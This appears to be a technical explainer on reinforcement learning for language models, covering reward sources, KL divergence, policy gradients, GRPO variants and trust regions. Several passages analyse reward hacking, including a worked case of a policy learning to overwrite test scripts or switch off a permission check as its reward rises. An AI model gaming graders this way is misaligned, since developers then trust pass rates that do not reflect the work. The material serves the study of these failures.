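# Reinforcement Learning as a Training Method for Deployed AI: Stability, Reward Specification and Safety

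## How reinforcement learning is used to train language models

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a family of methods that train a system by giving numerical scores to the results of what it tries and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding agents, use RL late in training, usually after two stages in which the model learns by imitation.

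A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers adjust the model's parameters (its internal numbers) so that it predicts the next token well across trillions of tokens of text. In its report on the reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft AI (2026) describes the pretrained model as broadly knowledgeable but unspecified, meaning that nothing in it determines how it should behave, how it should work through a long task or how much computation it should use for an answer.

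Supervised fine-tuning narrows this down by continuing the same next-token training on examples of the behaviour developers want, such as questions with good answers or records of coding sessions. This stage can be large. *IQuest-Q1* (2026), on a model for command-line work, reports more than 240 billion tokens for a first round and more than 50 billion for a second. Developers differ on how much imitation should come before RL. Microsoft AI started its RL "from scratch", on a model that had seen no worked examples of reasoning, whereas the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes only a short RL stage after fine-tuning and calls the released model preliminary.

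Unlike supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to copy examples, reinforcement learning needs only a way to score what the model does, so it can reward solutions that nobody has written down.

### One coding task

Suppose a small calendar program treats 1900 as a leap year because it checks only whether a year is divisible by 4, when it should also exclude years divisible by 100 but not by 400. The developer puts the program in a sandbox (an isolated computer) and gives the model a written request to fix the bug, along with tools for reading files, editing them and running commands. The developer also prepares three tests that the model cannot see, which check that the program treats 1900 as an ordinary year and 2000 and 2024 as leap years.

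This package of task, tools, setting and scoring is an RL environment. The policy is the model, seen as a rule that gives each possible next token or action a probability. An episode is one attempt, from the request to the submitted fix, and a rollout is the full sequence of what the model writes and does during it. The tests are the grader, and the reward is the number they return, which here is 1 if all three pass and 0 otherwise.

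The developer has the model attempt the same task many times, and the attempts, called rollouts, differ because each token is chosen partly by chance. If 4 of 16 rollouts pass, the training algorithm makes the tokens in those 4 more likely and the tokens in the other 12 less likely. The updated model then produces new rollouts, and the cycle repeats. Microsoft AI kept runs going for thousands of these steps.

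Environments used in practice follow the same pattern on a larger scale. *SWE-Universe* (2026) describes a method for building coding environments in bulk. In these environments, a script returns pass or fail, and the model gets up to 200 turns of interaction per rollout. Before training, the team ran the model on the tasks and removed those that were too easy or too hard, because the algorithm has nothing to compare if all 16 rollouts pass or all 16 fail. The team also applied the method to Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a flagship model at the time, so its use extends beyond research experiments.

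A rollout can also fail through no fault of the model, for example because the sandbox crashed or a test was broken. In *IQuest-Q1*, errors that the policy caused count towards learning, the training code masks out faults in the environment, and a fault in the grader excludes the whole sample. *Train What You Deploy* (2026), which covers training a production coding agent, argues that rollouts should come from the same agent software that users will run. It says existing pipelines fall short of this in ways that bias the updates but do not show up in the reward curve.

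### Three sources of reward

For many requests no test exists. Nobody can write a script that checks whether a letter of condolence is tactful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) gets round this by asking people which of two answers is better and training a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey, set out the standard version. It assumes that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

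P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

A lead of 1 point corresponds to a 73% chance of preference and a lead of 3 points to 95%. Once the reward model fits the human choices, the developer trains the policy to maximise

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(policy ‖ reference model)

where x is the request, y the policy's answer and r the reward model's score. The second term is a charge for drifting away from a fixed earlier version of the model, and β sets how steep the charge is.

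Reinforcement learning from AI feedback uses the same mathematics but replaces the human judges with a model. This model may compare answers or score them against a written rubric. xAI used its strongest reasoning models as reward models to train Grok 4.1's style, personality and helpfulness, for which it had no objective check.

The third source is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a program checks the result against a known answer or runs it through tests. The calendar task is an example. Arcee's rule of thumb is to use a verifiable reward wherever a task has an objective check and a learned reward model elsewhere.

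Developers mix these three sources of reward, often within a single task. For software repairs, the *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a reward that combines test results, regression checks (which test whether everything that worked before still works) and a judge's assessment of the submitted patch. For tool use, it covers more than 150 simulated services, and the reward depends partly on whether the database ends in the right state and partly on whether a judge thinks that state is what the user meant. A label such as "verifiable" therefore usually describes only part of a reward. Each source also fails differently. A reward model picks up the raters' tastes, an AI judge passes on its blind spots, and tests miss whatever they don't cover.

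These sources came into use roughly in order. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots and Atari players from people's choices between pairs of short video clips. OpenAI applied the approach to GPT-3 in 2022 to produce InstructGPT, and RLHF became the usual way to turn a pretrained model into an assistant. Reasoning models followed, with OpenAI's o1 in September 2024 and DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025. These models write out a long chain of thought, shaped by RL, before they answer. In its April 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI describes "large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought". The computation used for RL also rose. Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, reports xAI's statement that it used ten times as much computation on RL for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. By 2026 the tasks had also become long.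 Thinking Machines Lab trained its Inkling 2 Small on "hundreds of thousands of long-horizon coding tasks", according to a company post quoted in The Tribune's *Thinking Machines unveils Inkling 2 Small model with 594 billion parameters*.

### Measuring how far a model has moved

The penalty for drift in the RLHF formula requires a measure of distance between two policies, as do many of the methods that keep RL stable. Two measures are used most often, and both can be defined using a choice between two tokens.

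In the calendar bug example, the model has written "if year" and the next token will be either "%", which begins a general rule about divisibility, or "==", which begins a special case for a single year. Suppose the reference model gives each token a probability of 0.5, and that after some training the policy gives "%" 0.9 and "==" 0.1.

Total variation is the amount of probability that one must move to turn one distribution into the other. Here 0.4 has to move from "==" to "%". The general formula is half the sum of the absolute differences:

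TV = ½ · (|0.9 − 0.5| + |0.1 − 0.5|) = 0.4

It runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no token in common.

KL divergence, named after Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler, is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, where the first distribution supplies the weights:

KL(policy ‖ reference) = 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368

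The KL divergence is zero only when the distributions are the same, and it has no upper limit. Its value depends on the order of the distributions, and putting the reference model first gives 0.511 for the same pair.

Two changes with the same total variation can have very different KL divergences. Suppose the policy raises one token's probability from 0.50 to 0.54 and, in another place, raises a rare token's probability from 0.01 to 0.05. The total variation is 0.04 in both cases, but the KL divergence is about 0.003 in the first and 0.041 in the second, some thirteen times as much, because the rare token has become five times as likely. The two measures are still related, since total variation never exceeds the square root of half the KL divergence. In the calendar example, that bound is 0.43, close to the true 0.4.

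The KL divergence of a whole answer also grows with its length, because it is the sum of the average divergences at each token. A small divergence of 0.003 per token adds up to 3 over a 1,000-token answer.

### What developers disclose

The companies behind the best-known models confirm that they use RL but explain little about how. OpenAI's 2025 system card for o3 contains a short passage on how the models learn through RL to refine their thinking, try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. Seventeen months later, the training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) repeats that passage almost word for word, without naming an algorithm, grader, environment or amount of computation. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI reports that it changed its grading during RL as part of its work on alignment (making the model's behaviour match what its developer intends), and that its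 training penalises cheating and unauthorised actions when they appear in tasks. The card does not give the size of the penalty or explain how OpenAI detects the cheating, both of which would matter for judging the result.

The training section of Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 refers to "post-training and fine-tuning" towards the values in Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how its models should behave. The section does not name RL. The next section mentions crowd workers who choose between answers. Such choices are used to train reward models, though Anthropic does not make that connection there. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, confirms the use of RL by listing, without further detail, "prompts and preference data used during reinforcement learning" among the contents of the training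 corpus.

European Union law requires providers of general-purpose models to publish summaries of their training content. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) does not mention RL. Not much should be inferred from the omission, because the form has fields for data sources and data processing but none for training methods. The current form will therefore not make RL graders or environments public.

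Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* briefly states that the model's reinforcement learning (RL) can use multi-step reasoning, problem-solving and theorem-proving data. xAI gives a tenfold figure for Grok 4 without giving the base amount. Stanford CRFM, a university centre that rates developers' openness, gave xAI a score of zero in its *xAI Transparency Report* for disclosure of how the company acquires training data. The guidance for that item uses human preference annotation for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as an example.

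Technical reports are far more informative. The Kwai report names its training objective (GSPO, a method that works on whole sequences) and lists what goes into each reward. *SWE-Universe* gives turn limits and the rule for choosing tasks, and *IQuest-Q1* describes which failures count. Large companies can publish such reports too, as Microsoft AI has done. But most of the detail comes from developers whose models are not the most widely used. Outsiders who want to know how RL behaves at OpenAI or Anthropic have to reason from other developers' models or from what the two companies choose to release.

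### Raising the reward, and having the right one

Wang and colleagues distinguish the true objective, which is what the developer wants, from the proxy reward, which is the number computed during training. In the calendar task, the developer wants a program that handles every year correctly, but the proxy reward is based on just three tests.

Suppose training goes smoothly and the pass rate rises from 25% to 100%. Some of the passing fixes implement the general leap-year rule. Others only add a line that makes 1900 an ordinary year, so they pass all three tests but get 2100 wrong. Both kinds of fix earn the same reward, which gives the algorithm no basis for favouring the general rule, and a better algorithm would not change that. The grader has to change, either by including a test for 2100 or by having someone read the patch.

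The opposite is just as possible. The developer could test every year from 1600 to 2400, so that the reward is very nearly the right one, and then take update steps so large that the model loses the ability to write working code. More tests would not help, because the problem is one of optimisation (whether updates reliably raise the reward) and not specification (whether the reward measures the right thing). A rising reward curve is evidence that optimisation is working, but it is almost no evidence that the reward is well specified.

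## The policy gradient: how reward changes what a model does

Reinforcement learning has to turn a score into a change in the model's parameters, but most graders' output doesn't show what to change. When the hidden tests in the calendar task fail, they return 0, and the developer can't calculate backwards through a sandbox and a test script to find which of billions of parameters to adjust. The policy gradient avoids this problem by treating the grader as a black box and using the probabilities of the model's answers, which the developer can calculate.

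### From a score to an update

Write π(y) for the probability that the policy produces the complete answer y, and R(y) for that answer's reward. The developer wants to raise the average reward, which is a sum over all possible answers:

J = Σ π(y) · R(y)

The gradient of J, written ∇J, lists how much J would change for a small change in each parameter. A small step along the gradient raises J. Changing the parameters alters π(y) but leaves R(y) alone, because the reward depends only on the answer, so

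∇J = Σ ∇π(y) · R(y)

Nobody can compute this sum, since it runs over every possible text. Sampling can estimate a sum only if each term carries the weight π(y), the rate at which that answer turns up, and here the weight is missing. A rule from calculus supplies it. The derivative of a logarithm is the derivative of the quantity divided by the quantity itself, which means that ∇π(y) = π(y) · ∇log π(y). Substituting this gives

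∇J = Σ π(y) · R(y) · ∇log π(y) = average of R(y) · ∇log π(y)

where the average is over answers that the policy itself produces. The developer therefore samples some answers, works out for each one the direction in parameter space that would make it more likely, multiplies that direction by the reward and averages the results. Ronald Williams published this method in 1992 under the name REINFORCE. Because the reward enters only as a multiplier, any grader that returns a number will do.

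The probability of an answer, π(y), is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so log π(y) is a sum with one term per token. The update therefore adjusts each token's probability.

The policy gradient cannot reinforce an answer that the policy never samples. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, therefore checked how often several pretrained models found a correct answer within eight attempts at a maths problem before any RL. All of them succeeded often enough to provide correct answers for RL to reinforce.

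### Why developers subtract a baseline

REINFORCE's gradient estimates are correct on average, but a single estimate can be far off. Suppose the policy chooses between "%" and "==" with probability 0.5 each, and a reward model gives them 11 and 10 points. Let the model have one parameter, the log-odds of "%" (the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to that of the alternative). Then ∇log π is +0.5 when the policy samples "%" and −0.5 when it samples "==", so the estimate is 5.5 half the time and −5 the other half. The average is 0.25, which is the correct gradient, but a developer can learn almost nothing about it from one sample.

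We can now subtract 10.5, the average reward, from each score before multiplying. Sampling "%" gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and sampling "==" gives −0.5 × −0.5 = 0.25, so each sample yields the exact answer. Real tasks never work out this exactly, but a baseline close to the expected reward reduces the scatter (the variance) in the same way.

The subtraction leaves the average unchanged because probabilities always add up to 1. For any fixed baseline b,

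average of b · ∇log π(y) = b · Σ ∇π(y) = b · ∇(Σ π(y)) = b · ∇1 = 0

Liu and colleagues give the proof token by token, where the baseline may depend on the request and everything written so far, but not on the token whose probability the update changes. The reward minus the baseline is called the advantage, and it measures how much better an answer did than expected.

### A learned critic or a group of answers

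A good baseline requires an estimate of the expected reward. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a 2017 algorithm that also limits the size of each update, gets this estimate by training a critic, a second network that predicts the final reward from the request and the partial answer. The critic often starts as a copy of the language model.

The critic's predictions can also replace part of the actual outcome, to a degree set by a parameter called λ. At λ = 1, the advantage uses the reward the answer received. At lower values, it relies more on the critic's guesses about intermediate steps, which reduces variance but introduces bias if the guesses are wrong. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer et al., 2024) compared four values of λ while training a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on human preferences, and the reward fell steadily as λ decreased. The paper also found that a plain policy gradient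 beat full PPO by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate, depending on the model and dataset.

Their explanation is that a pretrained model already puts most of its probability on a few sensible tokens, so its gradient estimates vary less than those of a robot controller that starts from random behaviour. This is plausible for the chat answers and summaries they tested. Their experiments do not cover agents that take 200 turns in a sandbox, where outcomes may be much noisier.

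REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) needs no critic. The policy answers the same request several times, and the baseline for each answer is the average reward of the others. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, subtracts the whole group's average from each reward, then divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. Dropping the critic also saves memory, since training holds two sets of weights (the policy and the reference model) instead of the three in PPO, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

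Suppose four attempts at a task receive rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.25, so subtracting it gives the passing attempt an advantage of 0.75 and each failing attempt −0.25. RLOO instead compares each attempt with the average of the other three, which is 0 for the passing attempt and 1/3 for each failing one. The standard deviation of the four rewards is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.433.

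| Method | Passing answer | Each failing answer |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the group average | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| RLOO | 1.00 | −0.33 |
| GRPO | 1.73 | −0.58 |

The first two rows differ by a constant factor of 4/3, which a change in step size would cancel. For a group of G answers, the factor is G/(G − 1). Within a single group, GRPO also only rescales the numbers, but its scale varies from one group to the next, which changes the training objective.

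### Groups in which every reward is the same

If all four answers fail or all four pass, each reward equals the average, so every advantage is 0 and GRPO makes no update (the division is undefined, and implementations skip the group).

This happens often. If the policy solves a problem with probability p, the chance that G attempts all agree is

p^G + (1 − p)^G

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) applies the formula to 215,608 maths problems that Llama-3.1-8B had attempted 64 times each. With groups of 8 attempts, an expected 44% of the problems would produce no update. Groups of 64 would reduce this to 17% but require eight times as many attempts. DAPO, a popular variant of GRPO, discards groups that produce no update and samples replacements.

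If a policy exploits a flawed test on every attempt, every answer in the group passes and the advantages are all zero. The gradient then stops reinforcing the exploit, but the reward doesn't push the policy back towards solving the task as intended either.

### What dividing by the standard deviation changes

A group of 8 answers that splits 4–4 between right and wrong has a reward standard deviation of 0.5, while one that splits 7–1 has a standard deviation of 0.33. GRPO divides advantages by this standard deviation, so it magnifies them more in the 7–1 group. Liu and colleagues call this a difficulty bias, since it gives extra weight to questions that the policy almost always or almost never solves. Their alternative, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), drops the division.

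It is easy to overstate the effect. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, uses the 7–1 group to argue that GRPO puts the most emphasis on nearly decided questions and very little on contested ones. This is true of the odd answer out, whose advantage is −2.65 when every answer in the 4–4 group gets +1 or −1. It is false of the update as a whole. Bay and Yearick prove that, for pass-or-fail rewards, the GRPO update from one group equals

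standard deviation × (average direction of passing answers − average direction of failing answers)

where an answer's direction is its ∇log π. Without the division, the multiplier is the standard deviation squared. If the two groups have equally large differences in direction, the 7–1 group gets 44% of the 4–4 group's weight without the division and 66% with it. The division narrows the gap and does not reverse it.

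Over many large groups, dividing by the standard deviation changes the objective. Subtracting the average alone raises the success rate p, while GRPO raises 2 · arcsin(√p). Under GRPO, one more percentage point of success on a problem the policy solves 5% of the time counts 2.3 times as much as one more point on a problem it solves half the time. A developer might want this weighting. In a simulation by Bay and Yearick, GRPO brought the hardest quarter of problems to a 99% success rate, compared with 88% for Dr. GRPO in the same number of steps. But each "problem" was a single adjustable probability, so the result is only weak evidence of how a language model would carry skills from one problem to another.

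In real training, the missing updates may matter more than the scaling. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) tracked groups of 8 and found that, on average, hard prompts contributed to 2.14 steps per run and easy prompts to 5.26. When prompts contributed, the scaling factor was only about 17% larger for hard prompts than for easy ones.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, describe a separate distortion that the division does not remove. A group of four answers produces an update only if at least one passes, so the average reward in such a group is at least 0.25 and a passing answer's advantage is at most 0.75. If the true success rate is 5%, that advantage should be 0.95. Passing answers to hard questions therefore get too little credit in the groups that produce updates.

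They do not claim that the group average is biased overall. Across all groups, including those with no update, subtracting the average gives the same unbiased gradient as RLOO, up to a constant factor. Their method gives hard questions more weight and improved results on five maths benchmarks, but the gain may come from that extra weight rather than from correcting an error in the gradient.

### How a rare exploit spreads

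The same mathematics describes how a policy can learn to exploit a flaw in its grader. Suppose the policy has two strategies for a kind of coding task. It makes an honest attempt with probability 0.99, and this passes the tests 20% of the time. It uses an exploit that always passes, such as overwriting the test script, with probability p = 0.01.

Let each strategy have one parameter, and let a softmax turn the two parameters into probabilities (it exponentiates them and divides by their sum). *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) gives the gradient for each parameter as the strategy's probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. The average reward here is 0.99 × 0.2 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.208, so

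exploit: 0.01 × (1 − 0.208) = +0.0079

honest attempt: 0.99 × (0.2 − 0.208) = −0.0079

The log-odds of the exploit are the difference between the two parameters. They therefore grow at a rate proportional to 0.0158, or in general to

2 · p · (1 − p) · 0.8

where 0.8 is the gap in reward between the strategies. At p = 0.5 the rate is 0.4, about 25 times as fast as at the start. With small steps of a constant size, the exploit takes roughly 3.6 times as long to go from 1% to 10% as it then takes to go from 10% to 90%. The early phase is slow because the policy seldom tries the exploit. With 16 rollouts per task, 85% of groups would contain no example of it. Each success makes the next one more likely, an effect that *Delightful Policy Gradient* (2026) describes for rare successes in general.

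A developer who watches only the reward would think training is going well. By the time the policy uses the exploit half the time, the average reward has risen from 0.208 to 0.6, but the share of rollouts that honestly solve the task has fallen from 19.8% to 10%. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows more generally that the share of answers a checker accepts can rise while hacks make up a growing share of the accepted answers, because expected reward depends only on the total share accepted.

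The choice of advantage also affects how soon an exploit spreads. If honest attempts never pass, only the exploit earns reward, so the pass rate starts out very low, as it would on an extremely hard problem. GRPO divides the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which is small when passes are rare. This speeds up the exploit's initial growth about fourfold with groups of 16 and tenfold with very large groups. The division gives a rare cheat the same extra weight as a rare correct solution.

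*Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) proves that when the options are fixed, this type of update eventually settles on the one with the highest reward, though it may take very long if that option is rare at the start. Here the exploit has the highest reward, so the update would eventually settle on behavior the developer doesn't want.

Unlike the two-parameter example, a language model may carry an exploit from one task to another, so that the exploit's probability rises on tasks where the policy has never tried it. *SimHack* (2026) allows for something like this in its method for predicting when hacking will become detectable. It multiplies the current rate of each behaviour by a growth factor and adds a term for changes that do not depend on that rate. The simple example is still a reason for caution about early checks, because an exploit that appears in 1 of 100 sampled rollouts,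 or in none, may be in its slow phase.

### One score for every step

Most rollouts receive a single score at the end. Determining which steps contributed to that score is the credit assignment problem. GRPO does little to solve it because it gives every token in a rollout the same advantage.

Suppose the one rollout in four that fixes the calendar program also deletes a log file. The deletion didn't help pass the tests, but its tokens get the same +0.75 as the tokens of the fix. In a failing rollout, a correct diagnosis of the bug gets the same −0.25 as the mistake that followed.

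Some of these pushes cancel out. If all four rollouts begin with identical tokens, the pushes on those tokens add up to 0.75 − 3 × 0.25 = 0. Over many groups, a habit that appears equally often in passing and failing rollouts should also receive no net push, although its frequency can drift considerably in the meantime. Averaging does not cancel the push toward an unwanted step that makes success more likely. If switching off a permission check lets the tests run more often, the policy gradient will reinforce that step for as long as the score does not account for it.

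A critic could do better in principle. If its prediction of the final reward does not change when the model deletes the log file, the deletion earns no credit. But *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) notes that critics are difficult to train when only the last token receives a reward, and Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, describe them as computationally demanding and often noisy. Ahmadian and colleagues found no loss in performance from treating a whole answer as one action. However, they measured the quality of the finished text, where a stray step does little harm, while an agent that can delete files must also be judged on its side effects.

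GRPO's original formula adds another distortion by dividing each answer's contribution by its length. A wrong answer with an advantage of −0.25 contributes −0.0025 per token if it has 100 tokens and −0.00025 if it has 1,000, so the update penalises each token less in long wrong answers than in short ones. Liu and colleagues found the same division in all five open-source PPO implementations they listed. When they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO, its answers kept getting longer after the reward began to level off. Dr. GRPO, which also removes this division, produced much shorter wrong answers. Answers still lengthened somewhat as the reward rose, so the bias explains only part of the growth that developers often take as a sign of deeper reasoning.

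### Whether reward becomes the model's goal

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner argued against the idea that a model trained with RL wants reward. The common description of RL as training a model to maximise reward can suggest this idea. Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. For example, an agent rewarded for eating pizza would be a reward optimizer if it reliably chose the reward without the pizza over the pizza without the reward.

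In the policy gradient formula, the reward is a multiplier on ∇log π(y), and the model need not observe it. An update strengthens whatever computation led to the rewarded tokens. Suppose three models write the same correct leap-year fix. One represents the goal as a calendar that works, another as passing the hidden tests, and another as pleasing whatever scores the attempt. Each earns a reward of 1, so the update strengthens a different computation in each model. Nothing in the formula replaces the goal of a working calendar with the goal of pleasing the scorer.

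The forum post *when is reward ever the optimization target* reports an objection from the writer Gwern, who considers reward to be the target for a broad range of RL algorithms. That is clearly right for a system that plans by searching for the actions with the highest predicted reward. In 2023 Turner added a note to his essay saying that it addresses model-free policy gradients, including PPO and REINFORCE. GRPO belongs to the same family, so this narrower claim still covers the methods in this section.

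Another reply, *two notions of a goal target states vs success metrics*, distinguishes two meanings of "goal". A success metric, such as reward, is the standard by which training selects behaviour. A target state is an outcome that the agent itself represents and acts to bring about. Training on a success metric does not determine the agent's target state. The two can also operate at different times, because a model whose training has ended still acts but no longer learns from reward. A system that keeps learning after deployment does both at once.

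Turner shows that a model trained by policy gradient need not aim at reward. He also expects that even very capable trained policies will not, but the formula does not support this stronger claim. Consider a policy that works out what each grader checks for and supplies it. If many training environments have flawed graders, this approach gets more reward than honest work, and its log-odds grow in proportion to the gap in reward, just as the exploit's did. At the same p, growth is 40 times slower with a gap of 0.02 than with a gap of 0.8, and with perfect graders it is zero. The approach must also appear in the policy's rollouts before any update can strengthen it. Whether RL produces reward-seeking therefore depends on the algorithm, the environments and what the model could already do.

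Finding an exploit does not show why the model used it. A model that hard-codes the answer for 1900 may be aiming for a high score, trying to pass the tests, or repeating a trick that worked before. To tell these apart, researchers have to change what the model believes about its grader and see whether its behaviour changes.

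## Trust regions: why each update is kept small

The policy gradient indicates which direction to change the model in, but not how far. It is exact only for the behaviour policy, the version of the model that produced the rollouts. With each step away from that version, the rollouts become less representative of what the model now does. Developers still want to take several steps on every batch, because long rollouts take a lot of compute to generate. Trust-region methods therefore try to keep each update within the trust region, the set of policies close enough to the behaviour policy that its rollouts can be used to predict their reward.

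### How old rollouts mislead

Suppose in the calendar task the model first decides whether to patch the faulty line or rewrite the whole date module. The behaviour policy patches the line in 90% of attempts and passes the tests in 50% of those. It rewrites the module in the other 10% and passes in 60% of those, so its overall pass rate is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 51%.

Rewriting looks better, so an update makes it more common. But both plans draw on the same parameters, and the update also changes how well the model carries out each one. Say a large update has these effects:

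| | Behaviour policy | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of rewriting | 10% | 90% |
| Pass rate when patching | 50% | 55% |
| Pass rate when rewriting | 60% | 40% |

The new pass rate is 0.1 × 0.55 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 41.5%, which is 9.5 points worse. The estimated change from the old rollouts was a gain of 10.5 points. Of these, 8 come from choosing the plan that used to work better, and 2.5 come from the changes in execution. The 2.5 is wrong because nine in ten of the old rollouts are patches, so the estimate gives too much weight to the small improvement in patching and too little to the damage to rewriting.

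If the model goes only a tenth of the way, the old rollouts predict a gain of 1.05 points and the real gain is 0.85. The error drops from 20 points to 0.2 because it is the product of two changes (how often the model picks each plan, and how well each plan works), and both are now a tenth as large. In this example, the best distance is about 26% of the way, and going beyond 52.5% makes the model worse than it was before the update. In general, according to *Safe Policy Iteration*, one policy's data give a good estimate of another's performance when the two lead to similar states, meaning the situations in which a policy has to act.

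### The identity and the surrogate

Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, are the usual reference for an exact formula for the difference in reward between two policies. For language models it reads

J(π) − J(μ) = average over rollouts from π of Σ A(s, a)

Here μ is the behaviour policy, π is the new policy and J is a policy's average reward. The sum runs over the tokens of a rollout, where a is the token and s is its context (the request and everything written before the token). The advantage under μ, A(s, a), is how much the expected reward changes if the model writes a in context s and μ then writes the rest.

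The proof uses the fact that each advantage is the expected reward after a token minus the expected reward before it. Adding the advantages along a rollout cancels the intermediate terms and leaves the final reward minus J(μ), the expected reward at the start. Averaging over rollouts from π gives J(π) − J(μ).

The catch is that the average runs over rollouts from π, and the developer has rollouts only from μ. The surrogate objective makes do with those:

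L(π) = average over rollouts from μ of Σ [π(a|s) / μ(a|s)] · A(s, a)

The ratio corrects for the choice of token, so a token that is twice as likely under π as under μ counts twice, but it does not correct for the contexts, which are still the ones μ reached. That omission caused the 20-point error in the example. Correcting it would require also multiplying by the ratios of all the earlier tokens, and these products vary wildly. For example, 1,000 ratios of 1.01 multiply to about 21,000, while 1,000 ratios of 0.99 multiply to about 0.00004.

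The surrogate can be computed without knowing each token's advantage. Qi and colleagues write it as the average of the answer's final reward times the sum of (ratio − 1) over its tokens, which gives the same value.

When π equals μ, the surrogate has the same value and gradient as the true gain. A sufficiently small step that raises one therefore raises the other, but this doesn't specify how small the step must be. Kakade and Langford gave an explicit answer for one kind of update, conservative policy iteration. The new policy acts like the old one with probability 1 − α and like the policy that looks best on the surrogate with probability α, and the possible error grows with α². Such mixtures are awkward for neural networks because the developer would have to keep both the old and new ones. According to *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025), no version of the method for learned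 approximations yet keeps its guarantee at every step.

Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, extended the result to any two policies:

J(π) − J(μ) ≥ L(π) − [4εγ / (1 − γ)²] · α²

Now α is the largest total variation distance between the two policies in any state, and ε is the largest absolute advantage. The discount factor γ, a number just below 1, gives later rewards less weight, so 1/(1 − γ) acts as the task's effective length.

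The right-hand side is zero when π equals μ, and it never exceeds the true gain. Any policy that makes it positive therefore raises the reward by at least that much. If the advantages are exact, repeating the procedure gives a sequence of policies whose average reward never falls.

The drawback is that the penalty is large. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, its coefficient is 39,600, so moving 1% of the probability in even a single state incurs a penalty of 3.96. Schulman and colleagues acknowledged that using this penalty would make the steps very small, so their practical algorithm departs from the theorem.

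### One TRPO step

Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO) maximises the surrogate subject to a limit on divergence:

maximise L(π) while the average of KL(μ ‖ π) ≤ δ

A limit replaces the penalty because, as *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) explains, no single penalty weight works well across different problems, or even throughout one run. The average over visited states replaces the maximum over all states because the maximum would require a separate constraint for each state. Schulman and colleagues found that the average and the maximum performed about equally well in their experiments, but the theorem covers only the maximum.

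*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a long overview of the field, sets out the calculation. Write d for the change in the parameters and g for the gradient of the surrogate. For small d, the surrogate rises by about g·d and the KL divergence is about ½ · dᵀFd. The matrix F, the Fisher information matrix, measures how much the policy's probabilities shift when the parameters move. The best step under these two approximations is

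d = √(2δ / gᵀF⁻¹g) · F⁻¹g

F⁻¹g is the natural gradient. Unlike an ordinary gradient step, which limits how far the parameters move, a natural gradient step limits how much the behaviour changes. It therefore moves the parameters further in directions that barely affect the output than in directions that affect it a lot.

F has one entry for every pair of parameters, so TRPO never stores the full matrix. The conjugate gradient method finds F⁻¹g by repeatedly multiplying F by a vector, which can be done without constructing F. A backtracking line search then tries the full step, measures the actual divergence and shortens the step if the divergence exceeds the limit.

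The policy in the previous section starts out using the exploit 1% of the time. If its only parameter is the log-odds of the exploit, F is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. With δ = 0.01, the formula gives a step of √(0.02 / 0.0099) = 1.42, which would raise the exploit's use from 1% to 4%. The actual KL divergence of that step is 0.017, which exceeds the limit because the formula for d is approximate. The line search halves the step, which raises the exploit's use to 2% with a divergence of 0.003, and TRPO accepts the update.

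The ordinary gradient here is 0.0099 times the reward gap of 0.8, so a rare exploit spreads slowly at first. The natural gradient divides this by F, which leaves 0.8 however rare the exploit is. This removes the slow early phase, just as it does for a rare correct solution.

Schulman and colleagues tested TRPO on simulated robots that had to swim, hop and walk, and on Atari games played from the screen image. They found that TRPO, despite its approximations, tended to improve the policy steadily with little tuning.

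### Why large language models do without it

Their policies had tens of thousands of parameters. For a model with 7 billion, F would have 4.9 × 10¹⁹ entries. Conjugate gradients avoid storing F, but each multiplication by F takes about as much computation as one or two extra gradients, and every update needs several multiplications. The line search adds further passes through the model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), an earlier overview, mentions a variant by Wu and colleagues that approximates F to make TRPO scale better. Qi and colleagues nevertheless say TRPO is hard to scale because it needs this second-order information (how the gradient itself changes).

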